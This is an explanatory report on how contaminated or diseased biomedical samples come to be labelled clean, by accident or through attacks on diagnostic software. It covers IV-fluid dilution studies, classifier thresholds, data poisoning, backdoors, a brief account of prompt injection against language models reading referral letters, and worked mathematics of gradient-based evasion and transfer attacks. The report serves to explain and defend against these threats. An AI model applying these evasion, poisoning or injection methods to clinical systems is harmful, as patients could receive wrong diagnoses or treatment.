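# Adversarial attacks on biomedical research and diagnosis: how contaminated samples come to be labelled clean

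## What does it mean for a contaminated sample to be labelled clean?

An adversarial attack on biomedical research or diagnosis is a deliberate change to a specimen, a data file or a program that makes software give a wrong answer about a patient or a sample. Hospitals and laboratories use such software to read scans, screen blood results for errors and compare DNA sequences with databases. Much of it uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. This report is about attacks that make the software pass a contaminated sample (a specimen containing material that should not be there) as clean, or a diseased sample as healthy. Accidents also cause this error, at many of the points where an attacker could.

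### From the vein to the report

Suppose a nurse draws blood through the catheter of a patient's drip, and some of the intravenous fluid enters the tube with the blood. The laboratory then runs a complete blood count, a routine test that counts blood cells and measures haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. To use invented numbers, if a quarter of the tube's contents is drip fluid, a true haemoglobin of 9.2 grams per decilitre comes out as 6.9, a white-cell count of 8.0 as 6.0, and a platelet count of 240 as 180. The analyser has correctly measured the diluted blood in the tube.

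AABB's *Machine Learning May Help Spot Contaminated Blood Counts* (2025), a conference report, describes how a patient's measured haemoglobin drops unexpectedly, a doctor may order a transfusion the patient does not need, and the value then rebounds by itself. The rebound reveals that a contaminated sample was labelled clean, but it appears only after a second specimen is properly drawn. When deciding whether to transfuse, the doctor has only the drop to go on, and a patient who has bled and then received fluids can show much the same result. Some cases remain unclear even afterwards, and *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* notes that there is no gold-standard method for finding these events in retrospect.

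"Clean" describes the specimen, not the patient's health. The laboratory's contamination check missed the fluid, so the check was falsely reassuring, while the diagnosis based on it was falsely alarming. Blood cultures, which laboratories grow to look for bacteria in the bloodstream, can go wrong in the same way. Lubin, Astles and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Clinical Laboratory Is an Integral Component to Health Care Delivery* that contamination can lead a doctor to prescribe antibiotics for an infection that does not exist. Contamination can also hide a disease, for instance when dilution lowers a dangerously high value into the normal range.

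Lubin and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) divide the path from choosing a test to acting on its result into eleven steps. According to a CDC training script, most diagnostic errors occur before anyone tests the specimen. To see where software can receive or give a wrong answer, it helps to divide the path instead into specimen, instrument, data file, model input, training set, reference database and report.

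The drip fluid corrupted the specimen. Even if the nurse had used the other arm, a badly calibrated instrument could have produced the same low numbers from good blood. The instrument sends its results to a data file, where a clerk can attach them to the wrong patient, a faulty connection can garble a unit, or someone with a password can overwrite a value. Software that checks for contamination rarely uses that file directly. It selects some fields, rescales them and may combine them with the patient's earlier results. The resulting numbers are the model input. Errors at this stage can be subtle. For example, if last night's sample was also diluted and the software uses that count as the patient's baseline, this morning's diluted count shows no drop.

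Developers train contamination-detection software on past blood counts, each labelled contaminated or clean. If they label many diluted counts as clean, the software learns to treat dilution as normal.

When part of the blood goes for DNA sequencing, the result depends on a reference database. Lubin and colleagues describe a laboratory step that produces short stretches of sequence, after which everything is computation, including working out what the result means medically. That interpretation needs outside data, such as ClinVar, a database that helps laboratories judge whether a genetic variant is harmless, harmful or of unknown significance. If such a database lists a harmful variant as harmless, the software can report a diseased sample as healthy even though it is working as designed. A correct warning can also get lost in the report, for example when the software flags the blood count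 in a comment field that the doctor's screen does not show.

### Thresholds and misses

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as contaminated or clean. Some laboratory checks only compare a single result with a fixed limit. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of artificial intelligence in clinical chemistry, describes a shift towards systems that combine several measurements or use a patient's history. Such a classifier usually computes a score and flags the sample if the score is above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. The table gives invented results for 1,000 blood counts, 50 of them truly contaminated.

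| | Flagged as contaminated | Reported as clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly contaminated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Truly clean | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly contaminated or diseased samples that the classifier flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly clean or healthy samples that it leaves unflagged, here 931 out of 950, or 98%. The 10 contaminated samples labelled clean are false negatives.

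A lower threshold would catch some of those 10 but would also hold back more good blood, and a higher one would do the reverse. Anyone who can raise the threshold can therefore let contaminated samples through without altering the samples or the model.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often contaminated samples are labelled clean. The classifier in the table is right 97.1% of the time. If a fault or an attacker pushes the scores of ten more contaminated samples below the threshold, sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, but accuracy falls only to 96.1%. A program that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time. Real checks can have much lower sensitivity than this invented one. A rule for spotting glucose-drip contamination caught 14 of 43 contaminated samples in use, according to the review *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)*.

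### One word for three problems

Biologists and computer scientists do not always mean the same thing by "contamination". In a specimen, contamination is foreign material, such as drip fluid in a blood tube or skin bacteria in a blood culture.

A reference database is contaminated when it contains DNA sequences from one organism filed under another. If cow sequences are filed under "human", software that relies on the database may count traces of cow serum in a human cell culture as human, and the culture passes as clean. Handling the culture more carefully won't prevent this, because the error is in the database.

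Computer scientists also call bad examples in a training set "contaminated". "Contaminated data" is the safer phrase for these, because a contaminated sample does no harm in a training set if its label is right and its measurements are genuine. A classifier needs such samples to learn to recognise contamination.

"Clean-label poisoning" is an attack in which someone alters training examples but leaves their labels correct. The term can be confusing because "clean" describes the label, not the specimen. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this a realistic threat because attackers can often supply examples without controlling who labels them. For example, anyone can submit a malicious program to certain security platforms, and antivirus tools or other outside methods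 then label it. In a blood laboratory, a clean-label poisoned example might be the record of a heavily diluted specimen, correctly labelled "contaminated", whose numbers somebody has slightly altered.

### Attacks and attackers

The main kinds of attack differ in when they happen and what they change. An evasion attack alters one input after training so that the model gets that input wrong. Data poisoning happens earlier and corrupts the training data. Its crudest form is label flipping, where the attacker changes the labels of training examples, such as by marking diluted counts as clean.

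A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in an image. The model can work normally on other inputs, so a test without the trigger may miss the fault. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model (a program that reads and writes text) has to read, such as a referral letter. The model may then follow them as though they came from the hospital.

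Which of these deserves worry depends on who is attacking. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish between the goals of disabling a system, extracting private information from it, and making it give answers that suit the attacker. Getting a contaminated sample labelled clean is an example of the last goal. They call an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows the system fully, including its training data and design, "black-box" if the attacker knows next to nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and see the answers, and "grey-box" if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. White-box assumptions are strong, and researchers make them mainly to find out how a system performs in the worst case. They also cover adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the system's defence.

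An outsider may be able to fool a classifier without ever seeing the model. For example, a clinic seeking approval might send altered photographs of moles to an insurer that runs them through a classifier before paying. The clinic can do this without breaking into the insurer's systems, because it alters only its own submissions. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), which describes experiments that made three medical image classifiers fail, points out that nearly all of the most successful published classifiers in the field start from one of a few standard networks. An attack that works on one such network has a fair chance of working on a related one.

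An insider, such as a technician who wants to hide a spoiled batch, knows which checks the laboratory runs and roughly where the thresholds are, and can access the specimen, the data file and the report. The technician has little need for a subtle evasion attack on a machine-learning model, because retyping a number is easier and has the same effect.

The supplier of a model or a database has close to white-box knowledge and controls the training set and source code, so one alteration could reach every customer. The supplier might want to get a mediocre product through a hospital's acceptance test, or a dishonest employee might act without the supplier's knowledge. But the supplier usually can't control a particular patient's sample. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors generally require control over both the training data and the later input, so a supplier would need an accomplice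 in the hospital or a trigger that appears in hospital data without anyone putting it there.

### Fraud, workarounds and the trouble with "attack"

A threat model also has to include the attacker's motive, and the best-known motive in medicine is money. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argue that American health care combines vulnerable software with unusually strong motives to manipulate it. Insurers and their contractors process billions of claims a year, increasingly with machine learning. Doctors and hospitals earn more when the software approves a claim, and insurers keep more when it refuses. The article puts medical fraud at $250 billion.

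Finlayson and colleagues concede that, as of 2019, nobody had found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. Their evidence is cruder behaviour that already exists. Some providers "upcode", meaning they bill for a more expensive service than the one they gave. Others submit only accurate codes, but choose them so that the insurer will approve the claim. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, since insurers were likely to reject that combination, and to bill instead for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure.

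The article then predicts, plausibly, how fraud could escalate. An insurer requires a classifier to confirm melanoma before it pays to remove a mole, so fraudsters submit photographs of other people's moles. When the insurer starts checking whose mole it is, the fraudsters use the right patient's photograph but alter it too slightly for a human to notice. The article also considers motives other than fraud. A doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid might type whatever phrases get the prescription past a risk-scoring program. A company might alter the images that a regulator's software will measure at the end of a drug trial.

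Much of this concerns false positives, whereas a missed contamination is a false negative. The mole fraudster wants healthy tissue to look diseased because a diagnosis of disease brings payment. Others have reasons to hide disease, including the trial sponsor, and in 2018 Finlayson and colleagues imagined an insurer that alters mildly positive eye images so that fewer patients qualify for surgery. The motive for hiding contamination looks weaker. Guidance that Lubin and colleagues cite sets 3% as the ceiling for blood-culture contamination, and laboratories can report the rates back to the units that drew the blood. A unit with a high rate would look better if the software missed a few contaminated samples. This motive is a guess based on incentives, with no documented case to support it.

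The *Science* article proposes that imaging and laboratory systems store a "hash" of each file when it is captured. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, so if the file later changes, a new hash will not match the stored one. The article leaves open whether to regulate early, and risk guessing the threats wrong, or to wait until the technology settles.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects to framing the problem as one of adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack is an input crafted to make a model err, whereas a workaround, which people who use automated systems produce all the time, is crafted to correct a model's error. He cites research on welfare caseworkers in Ontario, who learned to enter client data so that a scoring program reached the decision they thought the client's needs and the law required. The two are opposites in a laboratory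 experiment, where the right answer is known, but they can be impossible to tell apart in a clinic because, as Finlayson and colleagues themselves say, often nobody knows the right answer for the individual patient. Slee concludes that hashes would catch doctors who are correcting for a bad rule along with those who are stealing, and that casting doctors as the likely attackers takes the insurers' side in a dispute where insurers also game the system.

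Slee's point about definitions seems right, but his complaint about hashes is weaker. A hash shows that a file changed after capture, and the workarounds he describes mostly happen earlier, when a person decides what to type. He also reads the article as recommending delay, a harsher reading than its text supports. He argues persuasively, though, that postponing the question of governance hides a cost, since hospitals will compare the price of software with the price of doctors before anyone has counted what it takes to police the software.

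His distinction also applies in the blood laboratory, but there, whether a tube contains drip fluid is a fact that no insurer's rule changes, even if it may be hard to establish. A technician who knows that the nurse used the other arm for one of the 19 clean samples that the invented classifier wrongly flagged, and who edits the record so that the software releases the result, is using a workaround. The same edit, logged as the same keystrokes, to the record of one of the 40 contaminated samples that the classifier correctly flagged would release diluted blood as clean.

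## How do contaminated samples already pass as clean?

Hospitals already report many contaminated samples as clean by accident. In *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, published in January 2026, Carly Maucione, Nicholas Spies and colleagues searched a year of blood counts from the University of Utah and Washington University in St. Louis for signs of dilution by IV fluid. Their models flagged 9,767 counts, all of which had gone into patients' records in 2024 without a comment to warn the doctor.

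### Drip fluid in the blood count

To look for the drop and rebound that drip fluid causes, Maucione and colleagues grouped blood counts into "trios", each made up of a count and the same patient's previous and next counts, both within 48 hours of it. They built one model for each institution, using the current haemoglobin, platelet count and white-cell count, and their changes from the previous count and to the next. Because the model needs the later count, it can be used to audit a laboratory's past work but not to flag a contaminated sample when it is first tested. Only 38% of Utah's counts and 46% of Washington University's had both a previous and a next count within 48 hours.

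Hospitals have few confirmed contaminated samples to train on, so the researchers simulated them using real trios from 2021 to 2023, about 278,000 at Utah and 946,000 at Washington University. They picked half the trios at random, diluted the middle count by arithmetic, and labelled those "contaminated" and the rest "clean". Bench experiments with real diluted blood supported the arithmetic. The weakness is that the "clean" half still included any contaminated samples the hospitals had missed. If those were as common as in the expert review below, the training sets contained thousands of accidentally flipped labels. The published results do not show how much these errors reduced sensitivity.

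For the test, experts reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen trios at each institution. According to AABB, they judged 5.3% contaminated at Utah and 3.7% at Washington University. The researchers set the threshold at a score of 0.75 so that more than 80% of flags would be correct. At that threshold, sensitivity was 0.40 at Utah and 0.351 at Washington University, and specificity was 0.995 and 0.997, respectively.

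| Per 1,000 trios | Utah | Washington University |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated and flagged | 21 | 13 |
| Contaminated but passed as clean | 32 | 24 |
| Clean but flagged | 5 | 3 |
| Clean and passed | 942 | 960 |

The models are better at telling the two groups apart than these misses suggest. If one picks a contaminated and a clean trio at random, the contaminated one gets the higher score about 97 times in 100 at Utah and 96 times at Washington University. A lower threshold would have caught more of the 32 and the 24, but the researchers wanted few false alarms. According to AABB's account, the researchers trained the models on some of the expert-reviewed cases as well as on simulated ones, but the journal article describes training only on simulated cases. If any case was used for both training and testing, these results overstate how well the models perform.

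Across all of 2024, the models flagged 2.0% of about 110,000 trios at Utah and 2.3% of about 322,000 at Washington University. Maucione and colleagues conclude that contamination likely occurs in about 2% of inpatient trios. That looks too low, because the models miss more than half of contaminated counts. Correcting for misses and false alarms gives roughly 4% at Utah and 5% at Washington University. The correction is crude because it rests on 34 correctly flagged cases, but its results agree better with the experts' chart review. It would also mean that the models missed more contaminated counts in 2024 than they found.

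Every flagged count had gone out without a comment, but before the analysis the researchers had dropped any result that was not a number, such as "See Comment". A laboratory that catches a contaminated sample typically replaces the number with a comment, so most of the contaminated samples that laboratories caught never entered the data. Laboratories still reported thousands of contaminated counts, but the study cannot show what share of all contaminated samples these were.

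The best evidence that the flagged counts really are contaminated comes from a second tube. Staff often draw blood at the same time for a basic metabolic panel, a set of eight chemistry measurements that includes sodium, calcium and glucose, and fluid that got into one tube probably got into the other. The researchers found 4,143 flagged counts that had an estimated fluid share of at least 10% and a panel drawn within five minutes. A separate model, which uses only the chemistry results, classified 3,410 of those panels (82%) as contaminated too. Where both tubes were contaminated, their estimated fluid shares were loosely correlated, with the share in one accounting for about 56% of the variation in the other. The panels had slightly more fluid on average, as expected, because collectors should fill the chemistry tube first.

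In *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025), the chemistry model's specificity was 0.993 on internal data and 0.980 on data from elsewhere, so it should wrongly flag only one or two clean panels in a hundred. Chance agreement therefore can't explain 82%, and it is hard to blame the blood-count analyser or random noise. The comparison is less useful for ruling out that the patient's own blood was dilute, because someone who has just received litres of fluid might show it in both tubes. The paired panels also cover only the more heavily diluted of the flagged counts, and none of the counts the models missed.

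### From a diluted count to a transfusion

The median share of drip fluid in the flagged samples was 13% at Utah and 14% at Washington University. At 13%, a true haemoglobin of 8.0 grams per decilitre reads as 6.96 (8.0 × 0.87). *Red Blood Cell Transfusion* (2023), AABB's international guideline, recommends that doctors consider transfusing a stable adult in hospital when haemoglobin is below 7. At this dilution, a patient with a true value between 7 and about 8.05 would read below 7. The guideline allows a limit of 8 for orthopaedic surgery and for patients with cardiovascular disease, and in those cases true values between 8 and about 9.2 would read below the limit.

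Maucione and colleagues tried to count the transfusions that followed from such readings. They called a transfusion potentially unnecessary if the model had flagged the count before it, haemoglobin afterwards was above 8, and that later value was higher than both earlier ones. The last condition was meant to exclude patients who had really bled. In 2024, 686 of the 7,632 assessable transfusions at Utah (9%) met all three conditions, as did 1,690 of 27,980 at Washington University (6%). About four in ten recorded transfusions had no trio of blood counts, so it is unknown how many of those were needed.

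The researchers report that chart review agreed with the rule in 96% of cases, 81 out of 84 at Utah and 77 out of 81 at Washington University. This is weaker support than it appears, because the review seems to have left out the model's false alarms. The published rates imply 153 flags at Utah, of which 84 were correct, and 152 at Washington University, of which 81 were correct, and the review covered exactly 84 and 81 cases. False alarms were much more common among transfused patients, since a transfusion raises the next haemoglobin reading and so imitates the rebound that the model is meant to detect. The researchers had also developed the rule on the same cases. Still, there is other evidence consistent with the 6 to 9%. AABB reports that when experts reviewed 1,000 transfusions at each institution, they judged 8.1% and 7.6% potentially unnecessary.

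Most of these transfusions probably did no visible damage. Maucione and colleagues cite a reaction rate of 0.1 to 0.2% and a price of about $210 per unit of red cells. At one unit each, the 2,376 transfusions would have caused two to five reactions and cost about half a million dollars.

*Diagnosis of severe anaemia and positive antibody screening* (Krygowska-Okrój, Kurpierz and Ćwiklińska, 2023) describes a 73-year-old woman who nearly had an unnecessary transfusion. She received a drip at a Polish emergency department, and her first blood count gave a haemoglobin of 6.9, so the doctor ordered the tests that precede a transfusion. The next sample tested positive for antibodies against red cells, probably because a drug from the drip had got into it. The hospital sent a fresh sample to a regional centre, which found no antibodies. By the next morning, a new count had given a haemoglobin of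 11.1, and the doctors cancelled the transfusion. Krygowska-Okrój and colleagues think the delay caused by the false antibody result probably saved her from being transfused because of the false haemoglobin reading.

Her case also shows contamination making abnormal values look normal. In the first sample, her white cell count was 8.2 and her platelet count was 288, both within the normal range. The next morning they were 10.8 and 493, both above it. Some of the rise may have been a real change overnight, but dilution would also have hidden raised counts by lowering them into the normal range. No value in the first sample was low enough on its own to make the laboratory suspect contamination.

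Doctors sometimes treat a patient on the basis of a contaminated sample. *Flushing of an intravenous catheter* describes a case in which doctors gave a patient potassium and calcium because of a blood sample diluted with salt solution. Staff had only flushed a catheter with 10 millilitres of the solution, without starting a drip, and the phlebotomist then drew the blood close to it. The doctors began to suspect the sample after the treatment, when they saw the patient's heart tracing and the raised potassium and calcium in the next test.

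### Why routine checks miss it

Laboratories handle too many samples for staff to look at each result, so software automatically releases most results if they pass a set of rules. Some rules reject values that no living patient could have. Another rule, the delta check, compares a result with the patient's previous one. Shean, Maucione and Spies point out in *Intravenous fluid-induced specimen contamination and detection strategies in clinical laboratories* that a delta check cannot be used for a patient with no recent result, and that laboratories often set its limits too wide to catch moderate dilution. Contamination with lactated Ringer's, a common drip fluid, is harder to notice than contamination with plain salt solution because its potassium and calcium levels are closer to those in blood, so it shifts the results less.

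A sample can contain enough IV fluid to mislead a doctor and still contain much less than the samples that staff usually catch. *Impact and frequency of IV fluid contamination on basic metabolic panel results* (Spies and Farnsworth, 2024) examined samples that technologists at a St. Louis hospital had caught in routine work. The median fluid share was 18% for fluids containing glucose and 24% for the others. The study also calculated how various fluids would have changed 928,742 real metabolic panels. If salt solution had made up 10% of each sample, about half of the calcium results would have carried the wrong flag (for instance, "low" instead of normal), and 6.7% of the truly high potassium results would have come out as normal.

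Under the hospital's procedure, a technologist who suspected contamination called the treating doctor, and the laboratory withheld the result only if the doctor agreed. A doctor who believed the result could therefore overrule a correct suspicion.

Estimates of how often samples are contaminated vary widely. Shean and colleagues describe a year in which a laboratory's ordinary checks identified 0.1% of metabolic panels as contaminated, while the chemistry model flagged 2.5%. At a specificity of 0.993, false alarms could account for up to 0.7 percentage points of that 2.5%. Laboratories reporting to an international working group gave an average of 0.01% for non-microbiology samples, but according to *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, rejections for drip fluid can reach 2.2% of all samples. Wards with many catheters will have more contamination, but the 220-fold difference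 between those last two rates probably has a lot to do with how thoroughly each laboratory checks.

Measured sensitivity also depends on which contaminated samples are counted. The rule for glucose-drip contamination that caught 14 of 43 contaminated samples has a sensitivity of 33%. Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria (2024), in *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control*, also give the result for samples with glucose above 44 millimoles per litre, an extreme level. All 14 samples the rule caught were among the 19 above that level, which gives a sensitivity of 74%. The other 24 contaminated samples had high but less extreme glucose values, and the rule passed all of them.

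All of these figures depend on someone's judgement of which samples were contaminated, and that judgement is unreliable. Shean and colleagues note that expert reviewers did about as poorly as the language model GPT-4 on panels with simulated contamination. Spies also co-wrote most of the studies behind these figures, and much of the data comes from the same two institutions. The estimates would be much firmer if an unconnected group confirmed them, ideally with a chemical test of the suspect tubes.

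### A urine classifier that counts the miss as a success

In *Artificial Neural Network for the Fast Screening of Samples*, Ialongo, Ciotti and colleagues (2025) aimed to spare a hospital laboratory in Rome unnecessary urine cultures, whereas the blood-count models were meant to find contaminated samples. A urine culture takes a day or two, and bacteria that get into the cup during collection can make the patient appear infected. The researchers trained a small neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights) on 8,181 samples. Cultures had shown 89.6% to be negative, 6.9% positive and 3.5% contaminated. Contamination was more than twice as common in samples from women (4.4%) as in those from men (1.9%).

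The network could label a sample "contaminated" but rarely did, and it classed most contaminated samples as negative. Only the largest version, with 18 inputs, identified any of them correctly, and it identified very few. The version that Ialongo and colleagues chose uses two inputs, an automated count of bacteria and the level of a pigment called urobilinogen. The bacterial counts of negative, contaminated and positive samples overlap, so they gave the network little basis for telling the groups apart. The researchers know of no published evidence linking urobilinogen to the absence of bacteria, and they suspect that the network may have learned a chance pattern from data in which nearly all the samples were negative.

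Their main measure, the negative predictive value (the share of "negative" answers that are right), was 96.5%. But the researchers counted a "negative" answer as right when the sample was contaminated. There is some logic to this given the aim, since culturing that sample would have been wasted work, but a contaminated sample does not show whether the patient has an infection. If the laboratory recognises the contamination, it can ask for a fresh sample, whereas a doctor who receives a "negative" would take it to mean that there is nothing to look for.

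A high negative predictive value is also easy to achieve. Under the same counting rule, a program that called every sample negative would score 93.1%, because only 6.9% of the samples were positive. The network scored 96.5%, yet the published rates together imply that it passed something like half of the truly positive samples as negative. Ialongo and colleagues say that the network learned mainly to rule infection out because there were so few positive samples. Anyone who bought such a program because of its negative predictive value could have a classifier that passes nearly all contaminated samples and many infected ones, even without a software fault or an attack.

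### Heparin and melamine

People have also got contaminated material past laboratory tests on purpose. The early official tests for heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting, checked whether a batch delayed clotting as strongly as a known standard. According to *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin*, this relied on the assumption that a contaminated batch would be weaker and so would fail. In 2007 and 2008, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate got into the supply. It also delayed clotting, so the contaminated batches passed.

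Some patients who received contaminated heparin had severe reactions resembling anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic response. The FDA, the US drug regulator, counted 246 reports of deaths from any cause after heparin from January 2007 to May 2008, of which 149 mentioned allergic symptoms or low blood pressure. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious adverse events, and *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* gives more than 100 deaths in North America alone. The totals differ partly because a report establishes only that a patient died after receiving heparin, and many heparin patients are already gravely ill.

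Watching patients for reactions was an unreliable way to find the contaminated heparin. *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery* (Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2014) says it is likely that millions of people in the US received it, so only a small minority can have had a reported reaction. A Brazilian hospital used contaminated heparin without seeing any such reaction. Researchers there found the adulterant, about 5% of the drug by mass, by examining the drug's molecular structure.

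The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, treats the heparin contamination as suspected fraud. Its 2011 report, *Better Coordination Could Enhance Efforts to Address Economic Adulteration*, describes the substance as evidently added to make the product seem more valuable or cheaper to produce. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, a later comparison of crude and finished heparin, concluded that somebody had intentionally added the contaminants in the first steps of production. Chemistry is better at showing when a contaminant was added than why, but the financial motive and the early stage both suggest that it was deliberate.

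The US Pharmacopeia, which publishes official standards for drugs, then changed its tests. *Quantitative Analysis of Impurities in Unfractionated Heparin of Bovine Origin* explains that the heparin standard now includes two methods that examine the molecules themselves, and requires every batch to be free of oversulfated chondroitin sulfate. The new methods detect this adulterant, which the clotting test missed. A different adulterant could still pass if they do not separate it clearly from heparin.

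Melamine inflated the results of protein tests in a similar way. Common protein tests measure nitrogen, because protein contains a lot of it while fat and sugar contain none. Melamine, an industrial chemical, is rich in nitrogen, so it raises the reading without adding any protein. GAO names melamine in pet food as the other suspected case of adulteration for profit. In 2008 melamine also turned up in Chinese milk, where it hid that the milk had been watered down, and infants who drank it fell ill. The remedy is again to test for the adulterant itself as well as for the property it imitates.

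Machine-learning classifiers also rely on proxies. The urine network uses a particle count and a pigment, and the blood-count models use a drop followed by a rebound. An attacker who knew the proxy could target it, as the heparin and melamine adulterators apparently did, without knowing anything about neural networks.

### Attacks on diagnostic models

The heparin and melamine cases did not involve machine learning, and Maucione and colleagues treat their blood counts from diluted samples as collection errors. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. Finding out whether anyone has attacked a machine-learning diagnostic in clinical use since then would take a systematic search of incident databases, regulators' notices and news reports, and even an empty result would be weak evidence that no attack had happened.

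An attack can leave the same record as an accident. If a technician had deliberately diluted one of the 9,767 flagged samples, or scaled down its numbers in the data file, the blood-count model's input would have shown the same drop and rebound. Similarly, a misfiled sequence's entry in a reference database doesn't by itself show whether somebody misfiled it on purpose. Incident reports have a related weakness because they mostly begin with harm to a patient. The FDA learned from the heparin reports that people were dying, but identifying the adulterant took several laboratories and a combination of chemical methods. For a diagnostic model, investigators would need the original input and a record of any later changes to it. A hospital that hasn't kept these can't confirm an attack even if it suspects one.

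Attackers may also have had few targets, at least in laboratories. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, which covers research up to August 2026, finds that many uses of artificial intelligence in clinical chemistry still rest mainly on studies of past data or tests within a single institution. Maucione and colleagues' models, for example, have run only on old results, so fooling them would not have changed any patient's treatment.

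## How can a small change to the data reverse a classifier's answer?

An evasion attack can turn a classifier's answer from "diseased" to "healthy" by changing an image too slightly for anyone to see. The classifier adds up the effects of many inputs, so an attacker can change each input slightly so that all the effects push the answer in the same direction.

### How small changes add up

A simple classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant:

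s = w·x + b

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum of each input times its weight, b is the constant and s is the score. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 1 gives 0.73, and a score of −1 gives 0.27.

Suppose such a classifier estimates the probability of disease from a scan of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and flags the scan if the probability is above 0.5. A diseased patient's scan scores 1, so the classifier correctly flags it. An attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, a limit chosen to keep the change hard to see. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then lowers the score by ε times the size of its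 weight, so

largest possible shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If all 10,000 weights have a size of 0.01, their sizes add up to 100. With ε at 0.02, about five steps on a grey scale of 256 levels, each pixel can move the score by only 0.0002, but together they can move it by 2. That is enough to lower the score from 1 to −1 and the probability of disease from 0.73 to 0.27, so the classifier reports the diseased patient as healthy.

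If every pixel moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about 0.02, a hundredth as much as in an attack of the same size. A classifier can therefore classify noisy images accurately and still be easy to attack.

Suppose the classifier reads three blood values instead of 10,000 pixels, with the same weights and the same ε. The score can shift by at most 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, which takes the probability from 0.7311 to 0.7309. A classifier with only three inputs would normally give each of them more weight, but even with weights of size 1, the score can move by only 0.06. To move it by 2, the attacker would have to change each value by two-thirds of its range. If the haemoglobin scale ran from 0 to 20 grams per decilitre, that would be a change of about 13. With so few inputs, small edits are enough only for a sample that is already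 close to the threshold.

An image therefore gives an attacker thousands of values to change slightly, while a laboratory table offers only a few, which have to change much more. The altered values also have to be physiologically possible and consistent with each other. For example, Maucione and colleagues' blood-count models have nine inputs, but someone who edits only the middle count controls three numbers. The models calculate the other six inputs from those three and the neighbouring counts. Dilution lowers all three numbers by the same proportion, so raising only the haemoglobin would leave the other two suspiciously low.

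A large edit to a table can be as hard to notice as a small edit to an image. A doctor might see odd speckles on an altered scan, but a haemoglobin value of 8.0 typed over a 6.96 looks like any other. Some attacks on images also rely on plausibility instead of small size, such as those that remove a tumour from a scan or use an image generator to alter a chest X-ray.

### From weights to gradients

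This arithmetic comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* showed that even a simple linear classifier has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. Earlier explanations had blamed the complexity of neural networks.

In a neural network, the effect of changing a pixel depends on the rest of the image, so no pixel has a single fixed weight. But for any given image, one can calculate how much the score would change if each pixel were made very slightly brighter. These numbers make up the gradient, and for small changes to that image they can be used like the weights in the linear example. Calculating the gradient takes no special tools, since developers already use gradients to train networks.

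The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method, brightens or darkens each pixel by ε, depending on which change the gradient indicates will help the attacker. This single step may fail because the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent instead takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step takes a pixel further than ε from its original brightness, the method moves it back to that limit.

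Researchers disagree about how well the linear explanation fits large networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption, that a network behaves like a linear classifier near an image. The original image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. So the gradient is a good guide to which way to push each pixel, but the formula for the largest shift only roughly describes what happens in a deep network.

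*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes some rival explanations for why these attacks work. An early one was that adversarial examples are rare pockets among the possible inputs, but later work found that they form dense regions. Another is that networks learn features that predict the right answer but that a small change can disturb. Such features would be a subtler version of the proxies that the heparin and melamine adulterators exploited.

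### What the attacker needs to know

Attacks that calculate the gradient directly are called white-box attacks because they require the network's internal weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights but can estimate the gradient by submitting slightly changed inputs and seeing how the score changes. This may take a great many submissions for one image, and it is harder if the system returns only "flagged" or "clean" instead of a score.

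A transfer attack avoids those submissions. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, calculates an adversarial example for it, and submits that example to the real target. The more similarly the two models respond to changes, the better this works. In the linear example, suppose the substitute gives the wrong direction for 25% of the pixels. Those pixels push the score the wrong way and cancel out the effect of another 25%, so the score shifts by 1 instead of 2, and the probability falls only to 0.5. The attacker could make up the difference by doubling ε to 0.04, but the change would be more visible.

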